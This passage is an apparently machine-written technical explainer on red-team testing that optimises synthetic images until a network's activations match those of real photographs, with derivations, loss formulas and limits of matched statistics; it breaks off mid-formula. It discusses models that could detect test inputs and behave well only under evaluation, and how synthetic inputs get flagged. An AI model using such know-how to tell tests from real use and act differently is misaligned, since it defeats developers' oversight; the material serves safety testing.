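# Optimising synthetic inputs until a network's internal features resemble those of natural images

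## What the technique is and where it came from

Optimising synthetic inputs to match natural features is a method for testing neural networks. A tester starts with a synthetic input, such as a computer-rendered picture, and measures how the network's internal response to it differs from the response to real photographs. The tester then adjusts the picture in small steps to reduce the difference. If the method works, the network processes the picture much as it would a real photograph, so its behaviour on the picture is evidence about its behaviour in the world. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend), listed the idea among several tools for finding rare and serious failures before a system goes into use.

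Such failures are easy to miss because developers mostly train and score a model on its average performance. For example, the agents in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* navigate three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view, and on average they do about as well as people. The researchers then used an optimiser to search for maze layouts that made the agents do badly. They found mazes, some of them surprisingly simple, in which the agents never found the goal.

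For an agent that operates only in simulated mazes, a synthetic maze is a real input. Outside simulators, synthetic inputs are rarely equivalent to real ones. Suppose a tester wants to know how a photo classifier labels an ambulance lying on its side in the snow at night, but has no photograph of one. The tester renders the scene, and the classifier labels it correctly. It may still mislabel the real scene, because the rendering's smooth surfaces and clean edges may have produced a different internal response. This is a nuisance with a photo classifier, but it would be much worse with a capable model that behaved well on anything resembling a test and badly otherwise. Such a model would pass every test that used recognisably synthetic inputs, and its failures would appear only in use.

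Here, a model can "tell" a fake input from a real one if some quantity inside the model differs between the two and the model's behaviour can depend on it. This doesn't require consciousness or deliberation.

### Christiano's red team

A red team is a group that tries to make a system fail so that its developers can find and fix the failure before the system is used. In his essay on red teams, Christiano gives the group the job of looking for situations, however rare, in which a model would do something catastrophic, and testing the model on them. A person or program that searches for inputs on which a model fails is called an adversary, and here the adversary works for the model's developers. If an adversary trying hard to make the model fail cannot do it, the model probably won't fail by chance either.

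Christiano's tools range from flexible to authentic. The red team can synthesise an observation outright by rendering or generating it. It can edit a recorded observation, which keeps most of the real material but may leave visible seams. Or it can stage one by arranging people and props in front of a real camera, which gives authentic pixels but is slow and impossible for some events, such as wars. When a synthetic input is not good enough, the red team can improve it by trial and error, keeping changes that make it look more real to the model, or by gradient descent, which calculates which changes would help.

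Christiano's proposal differs from others in that its synthetic samples need only be indistinguishable from real ones to the model under test, even if people can tell them apart.

If a network is insensitive to the fine detail of shadows, the red team can leave the shadows in a rendering wrong. But looking at the rendering is not a valid check, because it could fool every human judge and still differ from a photograph in a way that affects the network. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the best-known evidence for this, adversarial examples, which are specially prepared data that look ordinary to a person but that a machine learning model treats very differently.

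Work on language models has often used the human standard instead. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes a search for test prompts that make a chatbot produce harmful text, with a second program judging whether each reply is harmful. The researchers wanted prompts in well-formed natural language because these represent failures that users may run into, unlike the nonsense strings that gradient-based search can produce. This standard makes sense if the concern is ordinary users, but it doesn't establish that the model responds to a fluent prompt as it would to a real conversation, and a prompt can meet either standard without meeting the other.

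### Activations, features and gradients

"The network's internal response" is easiest to understand in an image classifier such as AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton presented in 2012. AlexNet is small and old, but its parts are standard. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. Its output is a score for each possible label, such as "cat" or "ambulance".

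The layers between input and output each consist of many small units. A unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, for instance replacing any negative total with zero. The resulting number is the unit's activation for that image. AlexNet has about 650,000 units and about 60 million weights. After training, only the activations change from image to image, because the weights are fixed.

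A feature is a property of the input that some part of the network responds to. Units in early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and units in later layers to textures and parts of objects. In a network like AlexNet, units that apply the same weights at different positions in the image form a channel, so one channel may respond to a vertical edge wherever it appears. A feature can also correspond to a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of many activations.

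A natural input comes from the real data that the model was trained on or will process in use. A synthetic input is one that someone rendered, edited, generated or optimised. To compare the two, a tester can run many natural images through the network and summarise the activations, for example by each channel's average and spread. These summaries are called feature statistics, and the ones from real data serve as reference statistics, the target for the synthetic input.

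A loss is a single number that measures how far a network's result is from the desired one. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if only that number changed slightly. Gradient descent moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the slopes and repeats.

In training, the adjustable numbers are the weights. The developers hold the images and their labels fixed, and each step is

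w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where w stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. In input optimisation the roles switch. The weights stay fixed, and the numbers that move are the 150,528 values of the image x:

x ← x − η · ∂L/∂x

Unlike training, which changes the network, input optimisation changes the image and leaves the network unchanged.

Both kinds of gradient come from the same calculation, which runs backwards through the layers. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Carlini found this surprising because ordinary software offers nothing like it. A compiled program has no gradients that an attacker could use to find its bugs.

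An attacker uses this machinery with a loss that falls as the network moves towards a wrong label. For feature matching, the tester instead uses a loss that falls as the picture's activations approach the reference statistics. The technique is therefore closely related to the attack that produces adversarial examples, which is a reason for some suspicion. If a search can push a network into a wrong label with changes no person would notice, it can presumably also push the network's feature statistics into the normal range without making the picture normal in any other respect.

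### What the tester needs access to

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes three levels of knowledge that one system may have of another. Black-box knowledge is only a general idea of how the other system might work. Gray-box access adds the ability to send it queries. White-box access means having its weights and source code.

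Feature matching by gradient descent needs white-box access, or at least an interface that returns activations and their gradients with respect to the input. It also needs natural inputs for computing the reference statistics. With trial and error, the tester only has to read the activations after each change, but this is slow. Estimating the gradient for an AlexNet image by changing one input value at a time takes more than 150,000 runs of the network for a single step. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient at once, with about as much computation as a few runs.

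A tester who sees only a network's final answers cannot measure the difference in features. The tester could match the features of a different, open network and hope that the result carries over, but the evidence would then be about the open network. In practice, the method is available to developers and to outside testers whom they give access to the network's internals.

### Making the adversary's job easier

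Christiano returned to the problem in February 2018, in a post on how to keep a model from ever failing badly. He was mainly concerned with what he called malign failures, in which a system still acts competently but pursues a goal nobody intended. He thought eliminating all benign failures, in which a system is simply confused by a new situation, was neither necessary nor possible.

One of Christiano's three approaches was adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe and the model is then trained on them. He pointed out the weakness himself. If the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, the 20th takes about twelve days and the 30th about thirty-four years. Nature is far more complex than any training procedure, so it will produce kinds of failure that the search never reached.

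He responded by listing ways to help the adversary. It could use interpretability tools (methods for working out what a network's internals compute) to guess where the model might fail. A test could count as a success for the adversary if it merely triggered internal computation that would lead to catastrophe under other conditions. Verification, the attempt to prove that no bad input exists, could guide the search. The developers could make the adversary more capable, or change what the model receives as input so that the inputs are easier to fake. They could also let the adversary set some of the model's internal activations directly, which would cover even situations for which nobody can build an input.

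Feature matching is relevant to the last two items on the 2018 list, though it is not on the list itself. Christiano required that an adversary with direct control of the internals be able to produce any failure that could arise naturally, but not have so much freedom that it can trivially cause a catastrophe. Meeting this condition requires a rule for which internal states count as natural. Reference statistics are one candidate, because they describe the range of states that real inputs produce.

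In the same post, Christiano makes an argument about transparency, his name for looking inside a model, that also supports the technique. Gradient descent makes a model competent only through its performance on the training data, so nothing has made a part of the model intelligent if that part is never active on that data. A malign failure must therefore use machinery that is also active on ordinary inputs, and in some sense the model must already be checking during training for the conditions that would trigger it. If this is right, a check for whether an input is real should leave traces in activations that a tester can record on ordinary data and then match with synthetic inputs.

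Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher and the author of the *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted that any of this could provide a guarantee. He argued that adversarial training has to find every way the model could fail, because a single missed failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. He granted that an adversary with enough extra information might find them all, but he could not see how anyone would know that it had. He also read the transparency argument as assuming that models do not generalise well beyond their training data.

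Christiano rejected that last reading. He said he had claimed only that the intelligent parts of a model must do something on the training data, because the pressure to do well there is all that made them intelligent. Shah accepted the clarification. The two also argued over how demanding verification would be, and Shah conceded that his worry there was not a clear obstruction. Christiano's replies did not address the point about knowing that the search is complete, which still stands. Feature matching doesn't answer it, because a more realistic synthetic input makes one test more trustworthy but doesn't show how many situations nobody thought to synthesise.

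Later work went in two directions, one of them practical. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research used a language task with the simple rule that the text must not describe anyone getting hurt. They had human adversaries, some with software assistance, look for violations to train on.

The other direction is to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically without finding an input that makes it fail. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, now hopes to do this from the model's structure. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* also argues that the space of inputs is too large to search thoroughly. The estimate still needs a description of real inputs, and by one staff member's account ARC has spent very little time on that part. One of ARC's working rules is never to assume that two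 units are correlated because their activations were correlated on a hundred sampled inputs. The warning also applies to feature matching, whose reference statistics summarise such samples.

### What the evidence has to answer

Whether the technique is any use to a red team depends on three things.

1. **Can features be matched?** AlexNet has more than four activations for every number in its input, so a tester cannot expect to set them all at will. Matching a smaller set of summary statistics is a lighter demand, and the optimiser may or may not meet it.
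2. **Does matching make the input look real to the model?** The tester picks which statistics to match. The model's behaviour may depend on others, and with language models this turns into the problem of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.
3. **Does the test stay valid afterwards?** A rare situation ought to produce unusual activations. Pulling them towards the average of ordinary photographs may remove the very thing the tester wanted to show, so that the overturned ambulance ends up as a texture that resembles a street. Training on the results brings a further danger, which Christiano raised about transparency tools in 2018: after many rounds of selection, the failures that testers can recognise may be gone while the ones they cannot recognise remain.

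## How the optimisation works, step by step

To match features, a tester starts with a synthetic input that shows the situation of interest, such as the rendering of the overturned ambulance, and then follows these steps.

1. Choose the layers at which to compare activations, and set a few other layers aside for checking.
2. Run natural inputs through the network and summarise their activations at the chosen layers. Some networks already store such summaries.
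3. Run the synthetic input forward and record its activations at the same layers.
4. Compute the mismatch, a single number for how far the input's feature statistics lie from the reference statistics, and add any penalty terms.
5. Send the gradient of that number back through the layers to the pixels.
6. Move each pixel a small step against its slope.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the mismatch is about as small as it is for real photographs.
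8. Measure the mismatch at the layers set aside in step 1.

Soufleri, Saha and Roy give a short program for nearly the same loop in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2022). The program starts from 250 images of random noise and adjusts them together for 250 to 1,000 steps. They wanted to replace private photographs with synthetic training data. Most of the formulas below also come from work with other aims, such as making textures or improving image generators, so a tester has to adapt them.

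The choice of layers determines how much of the picture's content could be lost. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge trained a simple classifier using only feature statistics from the last pooling layer of an image network. The right label was among its top five predictions 87.7% of the time, against 88.6% for the whole network. Late-layer statistics therefore carry most of the information about which object is in the picture, so matching them to those of ordinary street photographs is most likely to erase the ambulance. Matching early and middle layers is safer, as is computing the late-layer targets from photographs with similar content.

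### An example with three numbers

Suppose an input has only three values, x = (3, 2, 7), and the tester measures two features:

f₁ = x₁ + x₂  and  f₂ = x₁ − x₂

Over real inputs, f₁ has mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and f₂ has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The loss is half the sum of the squared deviations, each scaled by its standard deviation:

L = ½ [ ((f₁ − 4) / 1)² + ((f₂ − 0) / 0.5)² ]

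Passing the input through the network gives f₁ = 5 and f₂ = 1. These values are one and two standard deviations too high, respectively, so L = ½ (1² + 2²) = 2.5.

The backward pass starts at the features. The slope of the loss with respect to a feature is its deviation divided by its variance, which gives 1/1 = 1 for f₁ and 1/0.25 = 4 for f₂. Raising x₁ raises both features, so its slope is 1 + 4 = 5. Raising x₂ raises f₁ and lowers f₂, so its slope is 1 − 4 = −3. Changing x₃ affects neither feature, so its slope is 0. The gradient is (5, −3, 0), and a step of size 0.1 gives

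(3, 2, 7) − 0.1 × (5, −3, 0) = (2.5, 2.3, 7)

Now f₁ = 4.8 and f₂ = 0.2, which are 0.8 and 0.4 standard deviations from their means, and the loss is ½ (0.64 + 0.16) = 0.4. A second step changes the input to (2.34, 2.3, 7) and lowers the loss to 0.208. With more steps, the input approaches (2, 2, 7), where the loss is zero.

The third value, x₃, never changes because no measured feature responds to it. If real inputs have third values near 1, the finished input is still far from natural, but the loss doesn't reflect this. The error is harmless if nothing else in the network responds to x₃, like the wrong shadows that Christiano's standard permits. But if some unmeasured feature does respond to it, the network can still distinguish the input from a real one.

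Too large a step can increase the loss. With a step size of 0.3, the first move would overshoot to (1.5, 2.9, 7) and raise the loss to 4.0. The feature with the smallest standard deviation limits the step size, so the other features converge slowly. Researchers therefore seldom use plain gradient descent. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, add momentum, so each step also includes nine tenths of the previous one. Gatys and colleagues use L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients. A third common choice is Adam, which adapts the step size separately for each pixel.

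### Where the reference statistics come from

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations to keep training stable. In training, such a layer takes the images that the network is processing together (a mini-batch) and computes the mean μ and variance σ² of each channel over all of them. It then replaces each activation z with

(z − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In use, images may arrive one at a time, and then there is no mini-batch to average over. As *Source-free Domain Adaptation via Distributional Alignment by Matching Batch Normalization Statistics* (2021) explains, the layer therefore keeps weighted running averages of its training means and variances and applies those instead.

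These running averages can serve as the reference statistics. *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) uses them in a method called DeepInversion, which turns random noise into recognisable images without using any real photographs. A tester who copies the approach has to run the network in inference mode, because in training mode each layer would rescale the synthetic batch to the usual mean and variance, which would remove much of the mismatch before it reached later layers.

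Stored statistics describe the whole training set, including unrelated scenes such as beaches and kitchens, which is a drawback for a red team testing a specific scene. For an ambulance at night in snow, a few thousand real photographs of winter streets would make a better reference set. Computing statistics from them takes one forward pass per photograph. AlexNet predates batch normalisation and stores no such statistics, so the tester has to compute them for that network anyway.

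The same is true of transformers, the architecture behind language models and many recent image models. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. It normally has no batch normalisation layers and stores no input statistics. *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) computes the mean and standard deviation of each layer's input from real data and saves them. *InvCoSS* (Luo, Rui and colleagues, 2025) does much the same with medical images, passing the entire dataset through the network once after the last round of training and merging the statistics batch by batch.

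The merging needs one correction, because averaging the batches' variances would lose the differences between their means. If one batch of activations is (0, 0) and the next is (2, 2), each has variance 0, but together they have variance 1. When N earlier samples with mean μ and variance σ² meet n new ones with mean μ′ and variance σ′², the combined variance is

(Nσ² + nσ′²) / (N + n) + Nn (μ − μ′)² / (N + n)²

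Other researchers use no real data. Heo and Choi (2025), in *Patch Rebirth*, describe substitutes that use a transformer's own structure, such as the similarity between patches. These are useful to people who have lost the training data, but a tester who works for the developers usually has real inputs and can measure the statistics directly. Heo and Choi also report that optimising 128 images for a mid-sized vision transformer takes about an hour on one workstation graphics card, or roughly half a minute per image.

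### Measures of mismatch

The simplest measure compares each channel's mean and spread. With hats for the synthetic input and l for the layer, it is

L = Σₗ ( ‖μ̂ₗ − μₗ‖² + ‖σ̂ₗ − σₗ‖² )

where μₗ and σₗ list the means and standard deviations of all channels in the layer. Yin and colleagues use variances in place of standard deviations and leave the distances unsquared. In either form, a channel with activations near 100 counts for far more than one with activations near 0.1, unless the tester divides by the reference standard deviation as in the example above.

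Tong and colleagues avoid the scaling problem by treating each channel as a bell curve and computing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For one channel it is

ln(σ/σ̂) + (σ̂² + (μ̂ − μ)²) / 2σ² − ½

This divergence also grows faster than the squared difference when the synthetic activations become too uniform. If the means agree and the reference standard deviation is 1, reducing the synthetic standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the squared difference only from 0.81 to 0.98, but raises the divergence from 1.8 to 4.1.

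Neither measure registers which channels are active together. Suppose that at three positions in an image, one channel has activations (1, 0, 2). A second channel could have (1, 0, 2) as well, or it could have (0, 2, 1). Its mean and variance are the same either way, but in the first case the two features occur in the same places and in the second they mostly don't. A Gram matrix captures the difference. Its entry for channels i and j multiplies their activations at each position k and adds up the products:

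Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

Here the entry for the pair is 5 in the first case and 2 in the second. For a layer with N channels and M positions, the loss that Gatys and colleagues use is

E = (1 / 4N²M²) Σᵢⱼ (Gᵢⱼ − Ĝᵢⱼ)²

and its gradient with respect to the synthetic activations is (Ĝ − G) F̂ / N²M². Backpropagation carries this to the pixels.

Gram matrices don't capture layout, because rearranging the positions in every channel in the same way leaves every sum unchanged. This suits textures but not a street scene, where the sky belongs at the top and the road at the bottom. Gram matrices also combine each channel's mean and variance into one number. A channel with mean 2 and variance 0 has the same diagonal entry as one with mean 1 and variance 3, so it makes sense to match the means separately as well. The matrices are also large. Gatys and colleagues needed about 852,000 numbers to describe one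 texture at all the layers they used, several times the number of values in an AlexNet input, though they could cut this to about 177,000 with hardly any loss of quality.

The third measure scales the whole deviation by the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair over real inputs:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which researchers also use as a detector score. If the features are uncorrelated, it is the sum of squared scaled deviations, or twice the loss in the three-number example. But suppose two features have a correlation of 0.8 over real inputs. An input on which both are one standard deviation too high has a D² of 1.1. If one is too high and the other too low, D² is 10, because real inputs rarely combine them that way. A measure that treats the features separately gives 2 in both cases.

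Scaling by the covariance is equivalent to whitening the features, which means transforming them so that over real data each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. *AdvFD* (2026) trains an image generator against a second network whose features are meant to expose differences between real and generated images, and it whitens those features. Without whitening, the second network could increase the measured difference just by making all its features larger.

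A layer with 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct variances and covariances. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that estimating them properly takes far more than 2,048 samples. With too few samples, the covariance matrix has no inverse and D² is undefined. Adding a small constant to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible but does not supply the information missing from the samples.

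| Measure | Reference numbers for a layer with 512 channels | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation of each channel | 1,024 | Which channels are active together |
| Gram matrix | 131,328 | Layout, and the split between mean and spread |
| Distance scaled by the full covariance | 131,840 | Anything that means and covariances do not record |

For most tests, scaled means and standard deviations are the sensible starting point, because estimating them takes only a modest reference set. Whether any of these summaries is enough to identify what a network responds to is a separate, theoretical question.

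### Sets of images and single images

Batch normalisation statistics belong to a set of images. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, write out the difference. For N images with H × W positions each, the batch mean of channel c runs over everything, and the mean for image n runs over that image alone:

μ_c = (1/NHW) Σₙ Σₕ Σ_w a_nchw  and  μ_nc = (1/HW) Σₕ Σ_w a_nchw

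where a_nchw is the activation at one position. If the reference mean is 4, two images with means of 0 and 8 match it perfectly as a pair, though each is off by 4. Gradient descent won't correct them. The slope of the mean term is the same for every activation in the batch, and it is zero for all of them once the batch mean is right.

Matching the variance as well only loosely constrains each image. In a batch of N images with exactly the right mean and variance, one image's channel mean can still lie up to √(N − 1) standard deviations from that mean. For batches of 256, the size Yin and colleagues used for small images, the limit is about 16 standard deviations. Real batches would hardly ever look like this, but the loss does not rule it out. This possibility matters to a red team because the network will process the ambulance picture alone.

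Optimising a single image against the stored statistics also works poorly, because the stored variance combines the spread inside a typical image with the differences between images. If the first is 3 and the second is 1, the layer stores 4, so a single image that matches the target must have a variance of 4, compared with 3 for a typical photograph.

A better target comes from treating each real photograph as one data point. The tester computes μ_nc for every photograph, then takes the mean m_c and standard deviation s_c of those values. The loss for a single synthetic image is

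L = ½ Σ_c ((μ_nc − m_c) / s_c)²

which is the loss from the three-number example, with channel averages as the features. The tester can treat each image's own standard deviations in the same way.

Some measures make sense only for sets. The Fréchet distance, the usual yardstick for image generators, compares the means and covariances of real images (r) and generated ones (g):

FD = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2 (Σᵣ Σ_g)^½ )

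Tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. When the features are uncorrelated, the distance reduces to the first measure above, the squared differences of means and standard deviations. A single image has no covariance across images, so a tester can use the Fréchet distance only for a large family of test images. Because 50,000 images are too many to optimise at once, Yang and colleagues keep the features of recently generated images in a queue. They compute the distance over the whole queue but send gradients only through the newest thousand or so images. These gradients adjust the weights of the image generator rather than individual pixels.

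### Penalties and the content term

The complete loss usually has four parts:

L(x) = L_match + λ₁ TV(x) + λ₂ ‖x‖_α^α + λ₃ L_content

The λs are weights that the tester chooses. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) weights the feature loss instead of the penalties, which is equivalent because only the ratios between the weights matter.

The penalties exist because networks trained to label images discard much of the fine detail, so that the feature loss says little about it. Mahendran and Vedaldi use two. The norm penalty is the sum of all pixel values raised to the power α, after subtracting the mean image. With α = 6, a pixel twice as far from the mean costs 64 times as much, which keeps values within a normal range. The other penalty is total variation, which adds up differences between neighbouring pixels:

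TV(x) = Σᵢⱼ ( (xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢⱼ)² )^(β/2)

With β = 1, a brightness change of 10 along a row adds the same smoothness penalty whether it happens in one jump or ten small ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this left isolated spikes in their images. With β = 2, one jump of 10 adds a penalty of 100, while ten jumps of 1 add only 10 in total, so the spikes disappear, but real edges fade as well. When Luo and colleagues removed the smoothness penalty, their medical images showed fine-grained noise and patches of wrong colour.

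Choosing the weights is partly trial and error. Mahendran and Vedaldi first divide the feature loss by the squared size of the target, so that it lies between 0 and 1 near the solution. They then set the norm weight so that the norm penalty is about 1 for an image whose pixels are all at the edge of the normal range.

A penalty can change values that no measured feature responds to. In the three-number example, adding 0.05 × (x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) to the loss would eventually bring the third value from 7 to 0. But the target of 0 is an assumption that isn't based on real data, and the penalty also makes the match worse, since f₁ now settles at 3.81 instead of 4. A total variation penalty is similarly biased towards smooth images, so a strong one would erase falling snow, which is full of small, sharp contrasts. A tester could instead penalise the difference between the image's total variation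 and that of real snow scenes.

The content term is meant to keep the ambulance in the picture. Yin and colleagues use a classification loss, which falls as the network grows more confident of a chosen label. That works for making training data, but it would invalidate a test of whether the network recognises an overturned ambulance, because the optimiser would already have pushed the picture towards the label "ambulance".

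The tester can instead hold the picture close to the original rendering x₀, in pixels or in the activations Φ of a fairly late layer:

L_content = ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖²

Starting from the rendering and not from noise helps as well. The two aims can still conflict, since the rendering's activations are what the matching term is trying to change. Huang and Belongie's work on redrawing photographs in the style of paintings suggests a way out. They first shift and rescale each channel of the original's activations:

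t = σ_ref × (Φ(x₀) − μ(Φ(x₀))) / σ(Φ(x₀)) + μ_ref

The result t keeps the original's spatial pattern but has the reference mean and standard deviation. It replaces Φ(x₀) as the content target, so that the content and statistics terms no longer conflict at that layer. In the paper, the reference statistics came from one painting, whereas a tester would take them from real photographs.

### When to stop and what to check

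The optimisation should not aim for a mismatch of zero, because real inputs themselves scatter around the reference means. For k features, their average D² is k. In the three-number example, real inputs therefore have an average loss of 1, and the synthetic input is already below that after one step.

In *Diverse Sample Generation*, Qin, Ding and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of overfitting in images that an earlier method had optimised to match batch normalisation statistics. They compared one channel's activations with the bell curve implied by the stored mean and variance. The synthetic images fit the curve more closely than real images did, at a distance of 0.040 against 0.120. The synthetic images also resembled one another too closely, with a variance of 0.009 in their individual statistics against 0.029 for real images, so a detector could flag them as too typical.

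They address this by allowing each statistic to deviate by a margin δ without penalty. The loss for a channel mean becomes max(|μ̂ − μ| − δ, 0)², and they treat standard deviations the same way. They assumed that no real data was available, so they estimated δ from random noise images. A tester with real photographs can set a better margin by measuring how far those photographs deviate.

The last step is to measure layers that played no part in the optimisation. Raw distances at different layers are on different scales, so Yang and colleagues divide the distance between generated images and the training set by the distance between new real images and the training set. A ratio near 1 means that the generated images are about as close to the training set as new photographs are. Recent generators score better than real photographs on the standard Fréchet measure, which uses the features of one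 older image network, but they are still well behind when the results are averaged over six different feature spaces. A test that used only the features from the optimisation would have missed this gap.

When a held-out layer shows a gap, a single number isn't enough to identify the cause. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the distance into contributions from individual directions in activation space. In one comparison of generated images with photographs, one of 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of the distance. That direction corresponded mainly to how simple the composition was. The generated images tended to show one object, while the photographs were cluttered. Such a difference would be a reason for a red team to leave the gap alone. If the test calls for one ambulance on an empty road, adding clutter would bring the statistics closer to those of natural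 images but change the situation being tested.

If the tester finds a gap in the set-aside layers, adds those layers to the loss and optimises again, they are no longer a fair check, and the next check needs new ones. *AdvFD* makes this process continuous by alternating between improving the generator and retraining the second network to find the remaining differences. A red team could do the same with its test images by training a new detector after each round.

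## Theory of what matched statistics can and cannot guarantee

A synthetic input that passes the check on the set-aside layers resembles real inputs in many respects, but the tester still needs to know what that resemblance guarantees. Probability theory provides one guarantee, which requires a much closer match than the optimisation aims for. It also shows how weaker matches can fail.

### What a complete match guarantees

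Let A be the full list of activations at one layer. A has probability distribution P on real inputs and Q on the tester's synthetic inputs. Suppose P and Q are identical, including every dependence between activations. Let g be anything the network computes from A alone, such as its final answer or an internal score for how realistic the input is.

Suppose a layer's activations A have the same distribution for natural and synthetic images. Then any function g(A) also has the same distribution for both, so nothing computed only from that layer can tell the two kinds of image apart. This is because g(A) falls in a set S exactly when A is in the set of activations that g maps into S, and that set has the same probability for both kinds of image. This is the simplest case of the data processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot increase the difference between two distributions.

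The inequality also covers imperfect matches. Let T be the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. A detector that reads only this layer, and receives real and synthetic inputs equally often, is right at most ½ + T/2 of the time, or 55% when T = 0.1. The model's failure rates on real and synthetic inputs can also differ by at most T, which limits how misleading a test on synthetic inputs can be.

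This bound is useful for common errors but poor for catastrophes. If the synthetic inputs never cause a failure and T is 0.01, real inputs could still cause failures 1% of the time. A developer who can tolerate one failure in a million needs T to be below about one in a million, and no one can establish that from a few thousand photographs. The worst case arises when failures occur exactly where the two distributions differ, as they would in a model that misbehaves only when it detects no sign of a test.

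The guarantee holds only if the matched layer determines everything the network computes afterwards. If connections skip that layer, the match must also include the values they carry. The condition is harder to meet in language models, which write a reply one word or part of a word at a time. Each new piece passes through every layer and draws on values stored from the prompt at that layer, so matching a single middle layer over the prompt doesn't extend the guarantee to the reply.

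P must also be the distribution for the situation being tested. If one natural photograph in ten million shows an overturned ambulance, a process that perfectly matches natural photographs in general will produce one just as rarely. To test how the network handles overturned ambulances, the tester needs to match the activations that real ones would cause.

Even a perfect match leaves room for bad luck. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, considers a model that has passed n tests on inputs statistically identical to real ones. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is

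m / (m + n + 1)

After a million clean tests, this is about 1% for 10,000 uses and about 50% for a million uses.

### Why equal means and variances are not enough

In real inputs, a feature might follow a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, while in synthetic inputs it is +1 or −1, each with probability ½. The synthetic mean is 0, and the square is always 1, so the variance is also 1. A loss that compares only means and variances is therefore zero, even though the two distributions differ.

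The next layer can already distinguish synthetic inputs from real ones. One unit can output the feature when it is positive and zero otherwise, and another can do the same for the negated feature. Their outputs add up to the feature's absolute value, which is always 1 in synthetic inputs but averages about 0.8 in real ones. A detector that flags values within 0.01 of 1 would catch every synthetic input and wrongly flag about 1% of real inputs.

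Matching more moments (the averages of higher powers) makes detection harder but not impossible. A feature that is 0 with probability 2/3 and ±√3 with probability 1/6 each agrees with the Gaussian on every average up to the fifth power. A detector can still distinguish it from a Gaussian feature because it takes only three values.

Matching covariances does not determine the joint distribution either. Suppose three features are each +1 or −1, where the first two are independent fair coins and the third is their product. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair is uncorrelated, exactly as for three independent fair coins. But the product of all three features is always +1, whereas for independent coins it is −1 half the time. Even a loss that uses the full covariance matrix would not detect this difference.

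Matching all the features' means and covariances across two sets of inputs is still useful, because every weighted sum of the features then has the same mean and variance in both sets. A unit first computes a weighted sum, so the match holds at that step, but it can fail when the unit applies its next rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The match is fairly likely to survive this rule if the unit adds up hundreds of nearly independent features, because such sums tend towards a bell curve whatever the individual features look like. It is most likely to fail for units that depend on a few features or on an exact combination of them.

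### Why an input can be too average

The average D² of real inputs equals the number of features, and the spread around that average determines how much an over-optimised input stands out. Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent features, each scaled to a standard Gaussian, so that D² is the sum of their squares. Each square has a mean of 1 and a variance of 3 − 1² = 2, because the fourth power of a standard Gaussian averages 3. D² therefore has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of √2,000, or about 45.

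An input with every feature at its mean has D² = 0, about 22 standard deviations below a typical natural input. This is the most probable single point, but almost all natural inputs lie far from it, in a thin shell at a distance of about √1,000 ≈ 32 from the centre. A detector that flags only large distances would give the all-average input a perfect score, but one that also checks for unusually small distances would flag it.

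Averaging the features of ten unrelated photographs to make a target has the same effect. The target's D² will be around 100, still 20 standard deviations too low. Aiming for a D² of 1,000 isn't enough either, since an input can reach that total with one feature 32 standard deviations from its mean and the other 999 exactly on theirs. A better target is the set of activations from one real photograph of a similar scene, which deviates from the average in a natural way. The standard deviation of 45 for D² assumes independent Gaussian features, so for a real network the tester should measure the usual range on photographs.

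### Undetectable observations for agents that act

So far the inputs have been separate pictures. An agent that acts over time, such as a robot, can also compare each observation with the previous one and with what it just did. Even if every frame is realistic on its own, the sequence could break the laws of motion.

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, define what it takes for a false sequence to go unnoticed. They study an attacker who replaces an agent's observations to make it perform badly. Let ρ be the distribution of whole histories, meaning all of the agent's observations and actions, when nobody interferes, and let ρ′ be the distribution under attack. An attack is ε-illusory if it does as much damage as possible subject to

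KL(ρ ‖ ρ′) ≤ ε

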